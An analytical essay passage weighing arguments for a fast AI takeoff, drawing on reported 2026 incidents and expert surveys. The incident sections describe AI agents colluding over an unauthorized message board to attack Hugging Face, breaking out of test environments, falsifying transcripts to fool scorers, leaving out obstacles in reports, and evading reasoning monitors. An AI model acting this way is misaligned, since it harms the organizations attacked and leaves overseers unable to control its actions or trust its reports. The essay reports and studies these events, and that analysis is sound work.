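| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 9 |

People at OpenAI therefore saw the behavior about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance. As with the rod flaw at Chernobyl, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

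OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved it after the attack, when the company knew what to look for.

No leap in capability surprised OpenAI here, so the case is weak evidence about the speed of progress in premise 1. It is better evidence of how long people take to notice and respond. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 40 percent in 55 days. At five times that pace, the upper end of MacAskill's guess for fully automated research, they would grow nearly sixfold in the same period, before anyone understood a warning that colleagues had already seen.

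### Coordination that nobody planned

OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages grew out of earlier training in which it allowed agents to work together. It found that such messages became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model, as did elaborate cheating, which the training sometimes rewarded. This resembles the experiments in which a narrowly trained habit spread to other situations, except that here nobody meant to train the habit.

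Outsiders have not confirmed that explanation. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to study how the behavior arose and could not question the internal model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a root cause investigation should cover, including whether the behavior appeared suddenly in training. If it did, that would support premise 4 more strongly, because developers would have had less chance to see the behavior in earlier versions.

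Together, the agents also achieved things that the investigators believed a single agent of similar ability probably could not, even if it ran for a very long time. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from them. Sharing discoveries also weakens any safeguard that relies on each agent being unlikely to get past it. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a weakness. If 1,200 agents search independently and share what they find, there is about a 70 percent chance that all of them learn of it. The real figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to try the same things, but testing a single agent would reveal almost none of this risk.

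Kraus had suggested that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion among AI systems. The attack is evidence against relying on that. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some refused and called it unethical. One hesitated because nobody had authorized harm to a real company, then took another agent's "GO" post as permission and went ahead. The agents ran on only two models, so they were close to the case of identical copies, where collusion should be easiest.

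### Useful models that can break into systems

MIRI argued that useful and dangerous abilities arrive together because both depend on persistence despite obstacles. OpenAI has since reported something similar in a post about a new long-running model. The company says earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its test environment. One example comes from an exercise in training a small language model in as few steps as possible. During the same exercise, the long-running model invented a better schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps, which is a small but real contribution to AI research.

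But a model's ability to break into systems is separate from its tendency to do so. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This supports the view that the danger threshold depends partly on a system's surroundings, and that developers can raise it without giving up everything that makes the system useful. It doesn't show that the same measures would work against a system trying to get around them.

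Anthropic's models also got into systems without permission. On July 30, the company disclosed that they had breached three organizations, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the public didn't hear about the earliest for at least three months. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.

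The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions in such tests. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 14 percent. At the measured rate, a company that launched 10,000 agents would have about 820 runs with unsanctioned actions, far too many for people to review one by one as they happen.

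### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, ranks "Critical" capabilities above "High" ones. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model 208 days later, on September 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index would rise 8 or 9 points in that time at its recent pace, which happens to be close to the 10-point window in the earlier example.

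The interval is only a rough estimate of the length of a window, because both levels measure danger. OpenAI's models were useful before they reached High, since they were earning money long before February. Critical may not be the point of irreversible harm, since Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has released them with stronger safeguards.

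The dates also record when OpenAI made decisions, which may have come before or after the change in capability. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI already had preliminary evidence in August that Astra might be Critical. The interval shows that OpenAI moved between two of its own warning levels for one dangerous skill within months, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a model might be useful for alignment research before it could defeat human correction.

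### Pauses, repairs and a shelved release

The same events can support a more hopeful reading, because people discovered the failures before anything irreversible happened and then changed how they worked. OpenAI stopped all training of the internal model on July 25 and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Engineers made aircraft safer in roughly this way, by studying failures and redesigning what had failed.

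Detection also seems to have become much faster. On September 20, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it detected the problem within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI had cut its detection time from days to minutes but still missed the standard it set in August, which was for staff to pause activity behind the most severe alerts within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false.

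OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access, 11 days after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded in some cases by finding unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

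In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17. The delay of almost two months shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes hold back a product for such reasons.

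It is less clear whether the replacement fixed the problem. In the system card that Zvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

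Learning from failures also requires finding the right cause. In early July, OpenAI's staff repaired the shared service and removed the agents' access, then restarted the security tests on July 7. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day, because the repair had closed particular routes without changing the models' tendency to look for new ones. Later measures are broader and include training models to stop when a task is impossible, but nobody has yet shown how well that training works in a situation as unusual as July's.

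Other companies can learn only from failures they hear about. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be trivial. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents but had publicly reported only 27. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI rejects the accusation of systematic neglect and says all large developers face such risks. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside research groups examine its internal systems, although it can withhold material.

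### Repair depends on being able to stop the system

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all these repairs and keep their conclusion, because the repairs were made while people were still able to switch the agents off. OpenAI held the weights, Hugging Face could cut off access, and the agents wrote down what they intended to do. Premise 5 is about a system that such measures no longer work against. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the July investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

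The incidents give some evidence on when such a system would begin to deceive. Harms had suggested that a system too weak to take over might never start scheming, but in July far weaker systems were already falsifying records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Every stated reason the researchers saw was to fool the scoring program rather than people. This favors the critics who expected early signs of deception, though cheating on a test is far from planning against one's developers.

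Warning signs may also get harder to read. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. In October, METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

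In a September essay calling for slower development, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like July's could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast has no published calculation behind it, but it describes the kind of change that would matter most, since agents that had spread to computers across the world might keep operating after their developer shut down its own computers.

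## What experts expect

Amodei's forecast is one executive's judgment. Other groups have surveyed many AI researchers, and a few asked about the argument's premises, including how quickly machines would go from matching people to far surpassing them and how hard it would be to give machines the right goals.

### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in October 2023, it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so each question was answered by far fewer people.

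About 300 experts judged a version of I. J. Good's argument. According to this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up further progress, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

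The 282 people who answered another question were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 percent within two years of that point and 60 percent within thirty years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found the same two medians a year earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the two-year median was also 10 percent in 2016, when the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent.

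The median of 10 percent is low, but it may understate support for premise 1 because the question's two years begin only once machines outdo human workers at every task, including physical ones. Such machines are already close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence. If AI automates its own research first and speeds up from there, much of the takeoff could be over before the two years begin. But the wording could also have raised the median, because it counted machines as "vastly better" even if they were only vastly cheaper.

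Of 1,274 respondents, 57 percent thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and 13 percent thought it was easier. Only 31 percent thought it was more valuable to work on today, so many considered it harder but not more urgent. They were responding to a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines that pursue a badly specified objective. This problem is roughly outer alignment, which MIRI considers the less basic difficulty. The passage doesn't mention self-improvement or having only one try, so the answers can't show how many researchers accept those parts of the argument.

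AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. AI Impacts warns that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers also predate all the 2026 incidents.

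Opinion may have changed since 2023. In that year's survey, 35 percent of 675 respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, and people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to takeoff speed.

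### Forecasts with dates

The Forecasting Research Institute puts more specific questions to a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50 percent chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

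Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019 and much slower than the pace METR has measured since 2023. Even at that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' medians therefore imply that progress would soon slow, which is nearly the opposite of premise 1. Some of the panel may have answered without the latest evidence, because METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, toward the end of the survey period.

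The institute's best-known figure on fast progress, 23 percent, is easy to misread. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute first presented it as the probability that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but later corrected the description. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will, even though the first is sure that most panelists won't choose it.

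The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The phrase "After All" suggests that the group had moved its date later at some point between the scenario and the update. The forecast is useful because people can check it soon.

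### Interviews about automated research

Survey answers give little idea of why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to an interview and, in August and September 2025, spoke to the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

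Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One researcher at a leading company argued that human time will stop limiting progress once a model can reliably rank its own answers.

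Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's models to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Neither group is neutral. Participants said academics win respect by criticizing and risk ridicule if they talk about an intelligence explosion, while companies need to impress investors and attract people who already believe. But company staff had seen internal models that academics had not.

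The sample can't show how common any of these views is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, others at workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had already thought about the subject were much more likely to be included, whichever side they took.

### Twenty-two authors and a chief executive

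*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) supports much of premise 3. Its 22 authors work for unusually varied employers and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research work within a few years, and they think people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously. They say preliminary evidence suggests that this could compress years of progress into months or less, but they give no probability that it will.

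They estimate how quickly software would improve, using a growth model like those described earlier. They start with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and average Ho and Whitfill's estimates of research returns (r) for three fields of AI. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that AI already does all the research and that neither chips nor data limit progress. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

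A skeptical respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey could accept this result. AI Impacts asked about technological progress in general, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a superhuman AI might not speed that up much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

On control, they are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. They warn that people who do less of the research will lose the chance and the skill to find its mistakes, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successor. But they treat extinction as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. They also think AI could become superhuman at computer security and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to consider limiting how far capabilities can rise in a given period, though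 such limits would help only if people could still enforce them.

Several of the paper's authors have a stake in its subject. Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft work for companies that could profit from automated research, and Anton Korinek lists Anthropic as an affiliation alongside his university. The paper also relies partly on earlier work by Davidson and Eth, who are among its authors. Conitzer agrees that outsiders should be skeptical of companies that may soon sell shares at very high valuations, but he doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product could do. The paper's proposals would also burden some of its authors' employers. Hinton and Bengio, who list no AI company among their affiliations, endorse the same conclusions.

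Amodei's call for slower development, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out the same month. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, he also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models. His interests are mixed too. Anthropic would lose revenue if it slowed down alone, but a slowdown that bound every company would help protect those already ahead, including Anthropic.

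Christiano's view in September is more surprising because he had made the best-known case for continuous progress. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This doesn't necessarily mean he now expects a sudden jump.

### Where the disagreements lie

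In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where experts disagree. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026 into conclusions and supporting premises. They then grouped the arguments about three subjects into 143 causal mechanisms, 70 of which concern existential risk. The mechanism pessimists cited most often was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

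The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found a contradiction in 82 percent of them. They traced each contradiction to the disagreements underlying it.

| Type of underlying disagreement | Share of disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40 percent | 29 percent |
| What will happen | 26 percent | 11 percent |
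| What is true now | 19 percent | 39 percent |
| What is desirable | 11 percent | 17 percent |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will rise gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. These disagreements are close to premises 1 and 5. LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replies that people can't rely on this pattern when there is no second chance.

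Podcast guests are not a representative group of experts, and the analysis doesn't address whose premises are right. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking how the models had extracted the arguments, not how the models had classified the disagreements. Still, the result helps explain why the 2026 incidents did not end the debate, since people can agree on every detail of the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about whether the next failure will be recoverable.

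Some of the evidence bears on the disputed causes. One of the optimists' arguments is that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it and it does not evolve. The retraining experiments weaken that argument, because models picked up broad misbehavior that nobody had designed.

Experts may also imagine different things when they use the same words, as Conitzer concluded about his October working group. The group met at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most people already viewed recursive self-improvement negatively. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list of conditions for going ahead with it. The others first had to ask whether a process still counts as recursive self-improvement if people supply the hardware or approve each step.

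Self-improvement might fizzle out. If it did take off, Conitzer describes three levels of outcome that people seemed to be imagining:

1. AI becomes far better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, but mostly stays in the digital world.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world, running factories and building robots, and people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI understands the world in a way that people can't follow, so they can no longer give it useful feedback.

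He doesn't know how anyone would show which level to expect. The difference matters for premise 5, because stronger computer security might preserve a chance to recover at the first level but would do little at the third. It also makes survey answers harder to interpret, since two people who both give an intelligence explosion a 30 percent chance may expect very different levels.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

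The table shows how forecasts of when machines will outdo people at every task have changed. For each AI Impacts survey, it lists the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving, as reported by Portfolio. Nobody can score these forecasts yet because no such machines exist.

| Survey | Year with a 50 percent chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
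| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The first and last surveys were eight years apart, so the expected wait would have shortened by eight years if the 2016 estimate had held. It shortened by 27 years instead. Forecasters who took full account of the evidence would be about as likely to move their date later as earlier, but these forecasters moved it earlier every time. They seem to have underestimated progress, at least judging by their own later estimates.

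Forecasts of smaller steps have done better. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. AI agents were doing this by August 2026 in the experiment that repaired ten alignment failures, which is early but compatible with the forecast. In 2025, one of Field and colleagues' interviewees guessed that a 40-hour time horizon might be another five doublings away. About 15 months later, METR measured GPT-6 Astra at roughly that level on its new tasks. Extending a measured trend worked well in this case, though most of the human times for those tasks are estimates.

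None of this directly tests anyone's judgment about takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models drafted under human direction, note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its forecasters against. They add that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The wording of a question can matter even more. In the 2024 survey, the forecast date was 2042 for machines that can do every task but 2098 for machines that can do every *occupation*.

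Respondents' median estimate of the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans within two years of matching them stayed at 10 percent from 2016 to 2023, while the date they expected machines to match humans moved 14 years earlier. They may have had good reason to treat the two questions separately, or they may not have thought much about how fast takeoff would be. One student in the interviews doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many researchers outside MIRI consider a fast takeoff possible, but they give little help in deciding whether the chance is 10 percent or 50 percent.
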